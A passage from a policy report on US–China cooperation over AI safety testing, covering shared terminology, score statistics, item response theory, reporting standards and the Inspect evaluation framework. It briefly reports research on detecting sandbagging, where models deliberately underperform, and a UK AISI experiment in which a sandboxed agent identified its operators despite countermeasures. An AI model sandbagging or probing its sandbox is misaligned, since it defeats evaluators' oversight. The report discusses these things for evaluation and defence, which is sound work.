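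*Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, a companion policy paper by Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues (2025), leaves out topics that are too sensitive or tied to existing tensions between the countries. It recommends that technical standards bodies discuss reliability, robustness and adversarial testing for commercial products, and keep national security out of those discussions. It recommends leaving tests for dangerous capabilities to the official government dialogue, where the two sides could try to agree on which domains to test and which red lines to set.

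### Two glossaries side by side

Translation adds another difficulty because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. On the title page of the official English version of TC260's framework, the word appears as "safety" in the document's name and as the "security" in "cybersecurity" in the committee's name. The word also covers the prohibited content that Chinese regulators test models for.

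American and Chinese experts have worked on AI terminology since 2019 in an unofficial dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua CISS. By early 2023 the Chinese side had proposed 64 terms and the American side 42, and they had jointly interpreted 25, according to Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security*. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains that they compared what each government's agencies had published on the first six terms, such as "autonomous weapons systems". Each side then issued its own glossary, without trying to merge the definitions.

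The American and Chinese definitions of "loss of control" differ, which shows why comparing them was worthwhile. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), which the American team has since expanded, defines it as humans being unable to direct or oversee an AI system. Li Qiang, a legal scholar who wrote the Chinese entry in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), found no established definition in Chinese writing on AI. He proposed one that also covers a system that fails to operate as humans intended, even if they could still stop it. Drawing on version 2.0 of TC260's framework, he included the uncontrolled spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons.

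If the planned incident channel carried an alert about "loss of control", an American official might think a model had escaped onto the internet when the Chinese sender meant that terrorists had obtained weapons advice from a chatbot. The weapons categories also differ slightly, because the Chinese one includes missiles instead of the radiological weapons in the American abbreviation CBRN. Both countries could explain these differences without revealing secrets, since both definitions are public.

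Even a precise definition can set a different threshold in each country. The American team defines a catastrophic risk partly as one that would permanently harm at least 20% of a nation's population. That is roughly 68 million people in the United States and 280 million in China, so an event that permanently harmed 100 million people in one country would meet this test in the United States but not in China.

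Larger groups have agreed on common terms. More than 100 experts from over 30 countries and international organizations compiled the International AI Safety Report 2026, according to Liu and Yuan's *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (2026). It groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society, which is close to TC260's scheme, but it treats loss of control as a malfunction, while TC260 lists escape from human control among the wider effects on society. Chinese and Western scientists also signed a statement in London in April 2026 that called AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse common threats, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). None of these texts commits either government, but they show that experts can agree on terms without exchanging secrets.

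### What readers can infer from a list

Outsiders already study Chinese taxonomies for clues about the government's priorities. China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification*, for example, cites the categories in a draft standard as evidence that regulators are considering physical safety and influence over people's minds as well as conventional cybersecurity. This information is useful, but Chinese officials chose to publish it.

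Omissions are less deliberate and harder to interpret. Siddiqui and colleagues report that in 2024 TC260 mentioned AI-made chemical and biological weapons in one version of a safety standard, then removed the mention from a later draft. The following year, TC260 covered weapons misuse in version 2.0 of its framework, so an American analyst who took the removal as a sign that Beijing had lost interest in the danger would probably have been wrong.

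Similarly, American developers listed persuasion as a dangerous capability, while Chinese documents hardly mentioned it. But Chinese regulations had long covered algorithms that can influence public opinion or mobilize people, so the concern may have existed under another name. The greater risk may be that a rival misreads such omissions, which the two countries can correct by talking to each other.

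Reporting thresholds can indicate how a government ranks threats. Biden's order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained on biological sequence data. A foreign reader could infer that Washington was especially worried about biology. But biological models also tend to be much smaller than general ones, so the higher threshold would have missed most of them.

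A more serious leak is possible when a threshold depends on a country's defenses. If a government says that danger begins once AI gives attackers modest skill, a rival may infer that modest skill is enough to get into its systems. Most published thresholds are too vague to reveal this. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often for relying on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* points out that Google DeepMind has two weapons thresholds that differ only in whether they concern "significant" or "severe" harm. Exchanging such wording would be safe, but it would not help two evaluators decide whether their tests measured the same thing.

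A developer can publish an exact risk threshold without exposing a country's vulnerabilities. For example, xAI set a limit requiring its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. This limit describes the models' behavior and does not reveal how well any country could withstand an attack.

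Governments could likewise agree on a shared scale with five levels of hacking skill, defined by the kinds of task a model can complete, while each keeps private the level at which it would intervene. Reporting where a particular model falls on the scale would still disclose its capability.

The explanations around a list may reveal more than the list. When TC260 released version 3.0, Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical center under the CAC, said that China urgently needed regular professional testing for contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and of the strength of safety guardrails, as 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) reported. His remark shows more about gaps in Chinese testing than the categories do. Talks on terminology invite similar remarks. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who worked on the glossary, told China Daily that it was partly meant to help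 understand why the two sides define things differently. Delegates can safely explain those differences by citing published reasons and public incidents.

### Whose definitions become the standard

Agreed terms can also favor one country without revealing anything. TC260's taxonomy lists as a safety risk the use of export controls by "individual countries" to block AI supply chains. If American officials accepted the whole taxonomy as common ground, China could cite it to call US chip controls a threat to AI safety. An American proposal to classify the release of open weights as a risk in itself would mainly affect Chinese companies, since most of their leading models are open-weight.

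Definitions matter more once they enter laws and contracts. LawAI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* says definitions can affect policy agendas and how well legal rules can be enforced. Both governments know this. Siddiqui and colleagues note that Trump's first administration positioned NIST to compete with China in international standards bodies, while Biden's created exemptions that let American companies work with Chinese entities on standards. TC260 wants to use the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed, to help align countries' rules and technical standards. Bessent similarly hopes to spread American guardrails.

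Refusing to discuss terms would not protect the United States from this, because China could promote its definitions elsewhere. Narrowing the agenda would help more. MacCarthy and Schonander already want to keep export controls and open-source policy out of the talks, and officials could leave the corresponding categories out of any common list. TC260's entry on model safeguards could be a starting point for neutral wording on open models. In it, TC260 notes that people can remove open models' safeguards and that developers can't update every copy, but also that outsiders find closed models' safeguards hard to audit.

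For most other terms, the two governments could do as the Brookings and Tsinghua teams did and print their definitions side by side, without adopting each other's. For an incident channel, however, officials in both countries would have to agree on one meaning, in both languages, for each of the few words that would trigger an alert.

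## Whether statistical and reporting methods carry any secrets

Two governments that agree on what counts as cyber misuse can still misread each other's test scores. The statistical methods for interpreting a score come mostly from survey research and school examinations, and are public. Some of the numbers evaluators calculate with these methods are more sensitive, because they can reveal something about a private test or an unreleased model.

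### How much a score can vary

Anthropic's Opus 4.6 solved 46% of 285 hacking puzzles in results that CAISI (2026) published in May. Another 285 puzzles of the same type would have produced a slightly different score. If the puzzles are independent and the model tries each one once, the standard error, which measures this variation, is

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.46 × 0.54 / 285) ≈ 0.03

where p is the share of puzzles solved and n is the number of puzzles. Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives the 95% margin, here about 6 percentage points. The model's success rate on puzzles like these is therefore probably between 40% and 52%.

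Evaluators who care only about these 285 puzzles can report a narrower margin of error, because they don't have to account for luck in the choice of puzzles. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which introduces the February 2026 report AI 800-3, calls performance on the fixed set "benchmark accuracy" and performance on similar questions "generalized accuracy". Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Two institutes could therefore correctly report different margins of error for the same data.

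The simple formula fails when tasks come in related groups. If ten puzzles involve attacking the same program, a model that understands the program may solve all ten. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes a correction that measures whether answers within a group tend to be right or wrong together, and widens the margin of error if they do. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correction tripled the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the test was about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. On a mathematics test that poses each problem in several languages, the standard error nearly doubled. A joint American and Chinese test that posed every task in both English and Chinese would need the same correction.

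Many evaluators still underestimate the uncertainty in their results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40 to 60% too small.

Repeated attempts at the same tasks add less information than new tasks, and Miller calculates how quickly the benefit shrinks. In his example, a model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 100% across tasks. Attempting each task twice cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and attempting it four times cuts it by half. Even unlimited repetition can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the variance from the choice of tasks remains.

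Comparing two models works best task by task. In July, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of the same 285 puzzles, about 7 points behind Opus 4.6, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). If an analyst has only the two scores, the standard error of the difference is √(2.95² + 2.89²), or about 4.1 points. The margin of error is then 8 points, so the gap could be due to chance. An analyst with both models' results on every puzzle can calculate the difference for each puzzle, which removes much of the variation caused by differences in puzzle difficulty. If we assume, for illustration, that the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls to about 2.9 points and the margin of error to 5.7, so the gap is probably real.

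The cruder comparison needs only a score and a standard error from each country, and Miller notes that it works even if the two countries used different random subsets of the questions. The more precise task-by-task comparison requires more disclosure, because someone has to see which tasks each model solved.

Evaluators can also calculate in advance how many questions they need. In Miller's example, a test needs about 969 independent questions to detect a 3-point difference between two models 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. To detect a difference half as large, it would need four times as many.

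### Putting models and tasks on one scale

A percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the test was. Item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for exams, estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. CAISI uses its simplest version, the one-parameter model:

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the probability that a model solves a task, θ (theta) is the model's ability and δ (delta) is the task's difficulty. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), turns θ − δ into p. A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e to the power θ − δ, so a given difference in ability between two models multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task.

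Evaluators estimate these values by making a table of which models solved which tasks, then using software to find the abilities and difficulties that best fit the table. CAISI's table in May covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks. CAISI gave equal weight to each of five domains, such as cyber and mathematics, so that a domain with many tasks would not dominate.

CAISI then converts ability into points, with every 200 points multiplying the odds of success by 3. In May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, a gap of 460 points. GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are therefore about 12.5 times as high (3 to the power 460/200). On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, its odds are 1 and GPT-5.5's are 12.5, a success rate of 12.5 / 13.5, or about 93%. On a harder task that DeepSeek's model solves 10% of the time, the same gap gives GPT-5.5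 a success rate of about 58%. CAISI's July report describes the scale as a factor of 10 for every 400 points, which makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times as high, but its success rate on the first task is still about 93%.

The one-parameter model assumes that every task distinguishes strong AI models from weak ones equally well. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on eight safety benchmarks with up to 192 AI models and found that it held on none of them. The paper uses a two-parameter model, which also estimates how well each task distinguishes strong AI models from weak ones. CAISI prefers the one-parameter version because it is simple and predicts results well.

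In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated test results under 18,000 sets of conditions and compared four ways of fitting item response theory (IRT) models. The methods fast enough for large benchmarks could give unreliable rankings and difficulty estimates when there were few AI models or their abilities were unevenly spread. So an American and a Chinese institute could feed the same results into different IRT software and rank the AI models differently.

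### What a test report should state

CAISI's reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 include most of what another evaluator would need to interpret the scores. They give the computing budget, which was 1 million weighted tokens for the hacking puzzles. Tokens are the fragments of text a model reads and writes. CAISI counts output tokens in full but gives input tokens less weight. The reports also name the scaffold, a standard one from UK AISI's Inspect software, and describe the settings. For GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, for example, CAISI used a prompt from the developer, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it.

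CAISI also lists the benchmarks it excludes and gives its reasons. It left two out of a cost comparison in May, one because a test run had technical problems and the other because CAISI's method couldn't yet handle partial scores. Without such explanations, readers might suspect that it had dropped inconvenient results. For the same reason, CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw any scores. An evaluator who runs 30 tests and reports only the 10 on which a foreign model did worst can make that model look weak without falsifying anything.

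Before relying on its own results, CAISI reproduced the developers' published scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. A much lower score would have suggested that CAISI had set up the model incorrectly. This check is especially useful between rivals, because it gives the developer less reason to dismiss a poor result as a mistake.

American guidance on these practices is public but unfinished. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents a first draft, NIST AI 800-2, released on January 30, 2026. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analyzing and reporting the results. CAISI accepted comments until March 31 and does not appear to have published a final version. One response, Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), asked that the guidance cover reliability as well as accuracy.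 Two agents with the same average score can differ greatly in consistency.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies, built on the draft in July. Its ten members include the United States and the United Kingdom but not China. The network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to record the settings they tried and discarded, report uncertainty, and compare their scores with the developer's. It recommends preregistration, or agreeing on the experiments before testing begins. It also suggests holding back 20 to 30% of the tasks for the final score, so that evaluators don't adjust their prompts to the tasks they report on. But the guide mainly covers simple automated tests. It leaves the particular difficulties of testing agents to other documents and excludes studies of how much AI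 helps people do dangerous work.

### What Chinese standards require

China has national standards on the same subjects. The Standardization Administration of China's *Testing and evaluation for metrics and methods* (2025) requires testers to use at least 200 items for each ability and average the results of three runs. It gives formulas for accuracy and for several measures of translation and summary quality, and a five-point scale for human raters. It also allows testers to use AI models as judges, with human checks. Zhipu, Alibaba and Huawei helped draft the standard.

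The standard does not require error bars. With 200 independent items, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 points after a single run. Averaging three runs reduces this to about 5 points in Miller's example, where success rates are spread evenly across questions. A Chinese report could therefore follow the standard exactly and show one model 3 points ahead of another when the difference is only noise.

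Omitting confidence intervals matters more when a test has a pass mark. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect in November 2025, requires that at least 90% of the sampled answers from a model used in a public service be free of 31 listed risks, from inciting separatism to leaking trade secrets. If 91% of 1,000 sampled answers are acceptable, the model passes, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 89% to 93%, so its true rate may be below the limit. Regulators could require the whole interval to lie above 90%, or accept the risk of passing some models that should fail. American statisticians could discuss this choice with Chinese regulators without mentioning any American model.

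### Why formulas and blank forms are safe to share

The formula for a standard error contains no information about tasks, models or threats, so an American who explains it to a Chinese delegation discloses nothing about American AI. These methods are also already public. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a free statistical software library, describes every routine in it as decades old. *AI Measurement Science*, a Stanford textbook, teaches IRT, and CAISI has published the equation behind its own scale. In July 2026, NIST launched a testing program that combines public scoring rules with held-out tasks, PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

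A blank reporting form is about as harmless as a formula. Every experienced evaluator knows that the budget affects the score, so an empty box labeled "budget" reveals nothing. A completed form, however, can reveal a good deal. CAISI's July report states that it tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview and two other American models with some safeguards switched off, which shows that it had access ordinary users lack. CAISI chose to publish this, but the same entry for an unreleased model might disclose that the model exists.

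Minimum numbers of tasks can also reveal priorities. The Chinese safety standard calls for at least 50 test questions for each type of political or discriminatory content but only 20 for each of the other risks, such as unfair competition, which shows that political and discriminatory content concerns the regulators most. China published these minimums deliberately, but a government that wanted to keep its own private could share Miller's formula for the number of tasks and let each country apply it.

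Publishing a list of tests chosen in advance creates a similar problem, because it would show what the evaluators consider important. They can avoid this by instead publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the list. Nobody can practically work back from the code to a long, detailed list. If the evaluators later show the list to an auditor, the auditor can recalculate the code and confirm that the list has not changed since the code was published.

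### What private difficulty estimates can reveal

An error bar can reveal the size of a private test, as in the earlier cyber and biology example. CAISI has not published the tasks in PortBench, which tests whether models can rewrite programs in another programming language, but its July report gives DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 43.8% with a standard error of 5.4 points. For a given average, scores vary most when every task is scored all or nothing, so if the tasks are independent, PortBench has at most about 85 of them (0.438 × 0.562 / 0.054²). This matters little for a programming test, but the same arithmetic would work on a secret test of weapons knowledge.

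Difficulty estimates for private tasks are more sensitive. Suppose CAISI told a foreign institute that a private hacking task had a difficulty of 1,500 points, and that an unreleased model solved it three times out of four. Those 3-to-1 odds put the model's ability 200 points above the task's difficulty, so the institute would learn that the model's ability is 1,700 without seeing the task.

A task's estimated difficulty may reveal something about a private model even if the model's results are withheld. If every model fails a task, the results show only that the task is very hard, and its estimated difficulty tends toward infinity, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out. A precise estimate for a task that all public models fail therefore suggests that the evaluators have tested a private model that sometimes solves it. The inference isn't certain, because evaluators can build in assumptions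 that keep the estimate finite, or estimate difficulty from how well people do. Even so, a foreign analyst would have reason to investigate a very high difficulty estimate with a narrow error bar.

Task difficulties combined with task titles could also show which steps of an attack are still hard for AI. That information would be as sensitive as the threat model in the power-grid example.

Some researchers want much more openness about individual tasks. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for this, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues demonstrate one benefit. They looked for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test or hides how it normally behaves. A model that fails easy items while passing hard ones looks suspicious even if its overall score is normal. In their experiments, they prompted models to be extra cautious on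 only some items. An auditor who knew each item's difficulty could catch at least 80% of these cases while wrongly flagging 10% of ordinary models.

This is a good argument for releasing difficulty estimates for public benchmarks, since anyone can already run the tasks and calculate the estimates. It is much weaker for private tests, because an auditor can't use the estimates without the tasks. American and Chinese institutes could pool what they know about public tasks and withhold estimates for private tests of dangerous abilities.

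### Linking an American scale to a Chinese one

If each country built its own IRT scale, a score of 1,000 on one would have no fixed equivalent on the other, even if both used the same size of point, because each scale's zero point is arbitrary. The one-parameter model uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 300 points to every ability and every difficulty changes none of its predictions.

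Exam boards solve this problem with anchor tasks, which are questions that appear in two different exams. In an invented example, American and Chinese institutes include the same five tasks in their tests.

| Anchor task | Difficulty, American scale | Difficulty, Chinese scale | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 620 | 280 |
| B | 1,000 | 690 | 310 |
| C | 1,100 | 810 | 290 |
| D | 1,250 | 940 | 310 |
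| E | 1,400 | 1,340 | 60 |

On tasks A to D, adding about 300 points seems to convert a Chinese score into an American one. Task E was relatively harder in the Chinese tests, perhaps because it was poorly translated or because American models had seen it in training. The analysts would investigate this and probably leave task E out.

An anchor task, unlike a formula, works only if both sides have the whole task. Developers in either country could then train on it, so each government should offer only tasks it can do without. Mathematics problems are harmless but make poor anchors for a hacking scale, because a model can improve at mathematics without improving equally at hacking. Old capture-the-flag puzzles are closer to hacking and already public, but models may have memorized the solutions.

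The two countries could avoid exchanging tasks by using models as anchors. Each country can test the same open-weight models on its own private tasks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that IRT makes it possible to compare students who took different exams, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a similar approach to place many models and benchmarks on one scale. If five open-weight models all scored about 300 points higher on the American scale than on the Chinese one, the institutes would get the same conversion as from the anchor tasks.

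The link would hold only if both institutes agreed to run the anchor models with the same settings, since a better scaffold or larger budget in one country would look like a difference between the scales. They wouldn't need to agree on settings for their other tests. Both scales would also have to measure the same general skill, because a scale for finding software flaws can't be linked reliably to one for writing convincing phishing emails. Linking the scales would let each government interpret the other's scores more accurately, so officials should decide whether they want that before their statisticians create the link.

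### What each side would gain from public methods

Better measurement helps developers as well as safety testers. Miller recommends his methods for comparing prompts and training settings, which is much of what developers do. In his example, comparing two versions question by question takes 969 questions, while comparing only their overall scores takes about 1,450. A team building an AI hacking tool could cut its testing by a third this way. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten well-chosen questions could stand in for each of several full safety benchmarks, cutting the cost of running them by 97 to 99%.

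These savings are real, but an official exchange would add little to them. Miller works at Anthropic, and his formulas have been public since 2024, so any Chinese developer can already use them. A good workshop might lead a Chinese team to adopt them sooner. That small effect would also apply to safety testing, where the United States wants Chinese developers to measure more carefully.

Talking about public methods would mainly help each side understand the other's reports. CAISI's own reports are easy to misread because they use "±" in two ways. In the May report, the "±" after a model's IRT score means a 95% margin, while in the July report, the "±" after the benchmark scores means one standard error, which is about half as wide. A Chinese analyst who missed this could think a result was twice as precise as it was. An American reading a Chinese safety report may find no margin at all.

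China would also gain a say in how others use these methods. A World Internet Conference think-tank paper calls AI evaluation a "hidden battlefield" of technological competition and says it affects who influences global governance rules. The ten-member network wrote its guidance without China, and Cai has said Beijing would not accept standards that only one side writes. Joint work on a reporting form would let China help draft it, with little risk to American security. American officials would still have to watch for choices that favor one country's models, such as how to weight each domain in an overall score.

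The two countries could begin with invented data. One institute would make up the abilities of 40 imaginary models and the difficulties of 500 imaginary tasks, use the IRT equation to simulate which models solve which tasks, and send the other only the table of results. Both would then estimate the abilities and compare them with the invented values. If their estimates differed, they could find out why before a similar disagreement arose over a real model.

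## Open-source evaluation software that both sides could use

AI evaluators need software to run their tests, and few now write all of it themselves. Most use an evaluation framework, which is a general program for testing AI models. Anyone in the United States or China can download several of the best-known frameworks for free.

### What a framework does

The evaluators in the hacking-puzzle example had to run 40 puzzles ten times each. A framework automates most of that work. It loads the tasks and correct answers from a file. For each attempt, it sets up a sandbox, such as the sealed-off virtual computer in the example, and runs the model in its scaffold. It then scores the answer by comparing it with the correct one or having a second model grade it, and saves a log of the whole exchange. To test another model, the evaluators change a name in the settings and rerun the evaluation.

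UK AISI released its evaluation framework, Inspect, in May 2024. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, hoped it could be "a building block" for other safety institutes, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform*. More than 240 people have since contributed code, and a companion library offers over 200 ready-made evaluations. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* reports that Apollo Research, a safety lab, dropped its own framework after trying Inspect for three months, and that METR built its testing platform on Inspect. CAISI also uses Inspect, including to evaluate Chinese models.

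Project Moonshot, from the AI Verify Foundation set up by Singapore's government, combines standard benchmarks with red-teaming tools. China's best-known framework, Shanghai AI Laboratory's OpenCompass, runs large collections of benchmark questions and publishes rankings of models. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence runs a similar platform, FlagEval. Although the academy is on the US Entity List, the exemption for published software should let an American evaluator use whatever FlagEval code is public.

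### Three joint exercises

The international network of AI safety institutes has published three joint tests, all run on Inspect, Moonshot or both. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested the open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. Their scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, differed by more than 5 percentage points, although all three showed the model eight worked examples before each question.

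The teams shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported that they found their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways and allowed different lengths of reasoning. After the teams corrected these differences, Singapore's score for the same model rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, almost the same as the American score of 96.4%. If the institutes had been rivals who exchanged only scores, each might have suspected the other of cheating.

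The three institutes also got different scores on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, this time because they had deliberately written different prompts. The British institute scored 73.3%, the Singaporean institute 77.5%, and the American institute, which had spent the most time on its prompt, 82.7%. Using the same framework would not have closed this gap, because each team would still have had to choose a prompt.

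For the second exercise, in February 2025, the members agreed on prompts for the cybersecurity tests beforehand and ran the tests with Inspect. This made the results quicker to review, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Another part of the exercise tested whether safeguards worked in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Human reviewers found that the automated graders made mistakes, especially in languages with little training data, such as Telugu and Farsi.

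The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. The United States did not take part. The other members dropped Cantonese and Malay from the test languages and added Hindi. Singapore used Moonshot to test whether agents would commit fraud or leak private information, while the UK, Australia and the European Union's AI Office ran hacking puzzles in Inspect. The two models that graded the fraud and privacy tests disagreed with human reviewers about 23% and 28% of the time, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. In the hacking tests, agents ran into faults in the virtual computers on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed. Even with a common framework, evaluators still have to check that each task is solvable.

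Even the published accounts of the exercise disagree. UK AISI wrote in its summary that Model F did worse when evaluators raised the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, and that Model E was largely unaffected. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, the full report by Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), says the opposite. A reader with the logs could check which account is right.

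*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined each member's role in the three exercises and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but there is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three. Allies may accept this division of labor, but American and Chinese institutes would probably each need to run the tests on their own computers, since neither could easily rely on results that only the other had produced.

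Adan and colleagues found no published exercise after July 2025. In December 2025, the network took its current name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. China is not a member and had no documented role in any of the exercises. Australia did the second run of the network's Mandarin tests in February 2025.

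### The same puzzles in Shanghai

Chinese evaluators could use the network's software without joining the network. Shanghai AI Laboratory ran its own hacking tests in Inspect, according to its technical report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). The lab used Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag puzzles that the network also used in its second and third exercises, though the settings were different each time.

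| Setting | Network, February 2025 | Shanghai AI Laboratory, July 2025 | Network, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs per puzzle | 10 | 1, with up to three submitted answers | 10 |
| Limit on each run | 100 messages | 30 messages | 2.5 million tokens |
| Temperature | 1.0 | Default | 0.7 |

The best model in Shanghai's test, DeepSeek-R1, solved 25% of the puzzles. That score can't be compared directly with results from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Shanghai allowed fewer messages, so a model that needed 60 to find a flag would have failed there but could have succeeded under the network's February limit. Shanghai also gave its agents unrestricted internet access, which could have helped them. The network now advises evaluators to turn internet access off unless a task needs it, partly because models may look up the answers.

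Task sets have also crossed borders. The third joint exercise included 31 tasks from Agent-SafetyBench, which researchers at Tsinghua University developed. It also used CAISI's published code for running Cybench, although the United States did not take part in the exercise. Concordia AI, an AI safety organization in Beijing, uses Cybench and other public benchmarks to track models from 15 developers around the world, according to *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*.

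The exchange of frameworks themselves looks more one-sided. None of the network's three exercises used OpenCompass or FlagEval, although testing a few models in both Inspect and OpenCompass would be an easy way to find errors in either.

### The engine and its contents

Evaluators can share a framework without sharing what they run on it. According to UK AISI's *Inspect* documentation, separate software packages can add new elicitation and scoring techniques, so an institute can keep its best techniques in a private package and still use the public framework. CAISI, for example, runs its private PortBench tasks with Inspect's standard agent. An institute can also publish its tasks and withhold its scaffold, which may be more sensitive because a strong scaffold can make a model considerably more capable.

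UK AISI has also published an Engineering Playbook (2026) that describes the systems around the engine, including how to contain risky tests, keep records of calls to model providers and run the largest open-weight models on supercomputers. The guide to running large models would be as useful to a company selling AI services as to a safety tester. Chinese companies already run very large models, so they would probably learn little from the guide, but it shows how general software can move toward the kind of infrastructure that Bucknall and colleagues rated as riskier to share.

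According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's institute recommends "selective disclosure". Under this approach, evaluators explain a test's purpose and method but withhold sensitive cyber or weapons datasets and details of how to break a model's safeguards. The network's members could share information this way with China as well as with each other.

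### Tampering and how to prevent it

A framework is an attractive target for spies because it handles private tasks and the passwords for unreleased models. Malicious code hidden in it could send these abroad or falsify results. If the scoring code rejected one in ten correct answers from American models, a model that solved 55% of the hacking puzzles would score 49.5%. With a margin of error of 12 points, that 5.5-point drop would go unnoticed.

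Open code makes such an attack harder but not impossible. In 2024 a contributor hid a backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, after spending about two years gaining its maintainer's trust. An engineer found the backdoor only because he investigated why some logins had become slightly slower. Part of the malicious code was in the packaged release that people downloaded but not in the public source repository.

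Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying people who find flaws. The same approach would suit evaluation software. Each institute could also choose one version (engineers call this pinning), inspect it, build it from source and keep a local copy. Both countries could confirm that they have the same version by comparing its commit hash, a code calculated from the software's contents and history.

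Pinning matters for Inspect because the software changes often. Version 0.3.271 was released on September 26, 2026, according to UK AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026), and its number suggests a new release every few days since 2024. A foreign institute could not review every release, but it could review the one it intends to use. It would also have to pin the many other software packages that Inspect relies on. A pinned version misses later security fixes, however, and keeps any backdoor it already contains.

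The institutes should therefore limit what a backdoor could do. They can run private tests on machines that can connect only to the model, so that a backdoor cannot send stolen material anywhere else. To catch false scores, they can rescore a sample of the saved answers with a short program of their own.

### What logs reveal and who maintains the code

Logs are a more ordinary way for secrets to leak. A full log of a hacking test may contain working attack code, and a log of a biology test may contain the instructions that the test was meant to keep from terrorists. Logs also contain the private tasks and the evaluators' prompts, and they can reveal who ran the test. In April 2026 UK AISI described an experiment in which an agent inside a sandbox identified the institute by name, worked out who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research, despite the institute's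 initial countermeasures.

The network's guide tells evaluators to keep full logs, including the reasoning of any model that graded the answers, but evaluators don't have to share them. An institute could send its counterpart a reduced version that contains the settings, error messages and software version but no questions or answers. Such a log would have revealed the different length limits in the 2024 mathematics test. The teams would still have needed to see some answers or the code to find the differences in how the programs extracted answers, which was easy to arrange because the questions were public.

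Relying on Inspect also means relying on its British maintainers, who could reject Chinese contributions or stop supporting a feature that Chinese institutes need. However, Inspect's MIT license lets anyone copy, change and distribute the code, so a Chinese institute could continue with its own version if relations broke down. The two versions would gradually diverge, and their scores might too. American institutes would face the same problem if they came to depend on OpenCompass.

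### What an agreement would add

Shanghai used Inspect and the network used Tsinghua's tasks without needing a government agreement. Officials who want common software could leave those arrangements as they are. An agreement would be more useful for making results comparable, since the Cybench runs show that institutes can use the same engine and puzzles and still produce scores that mean different things.

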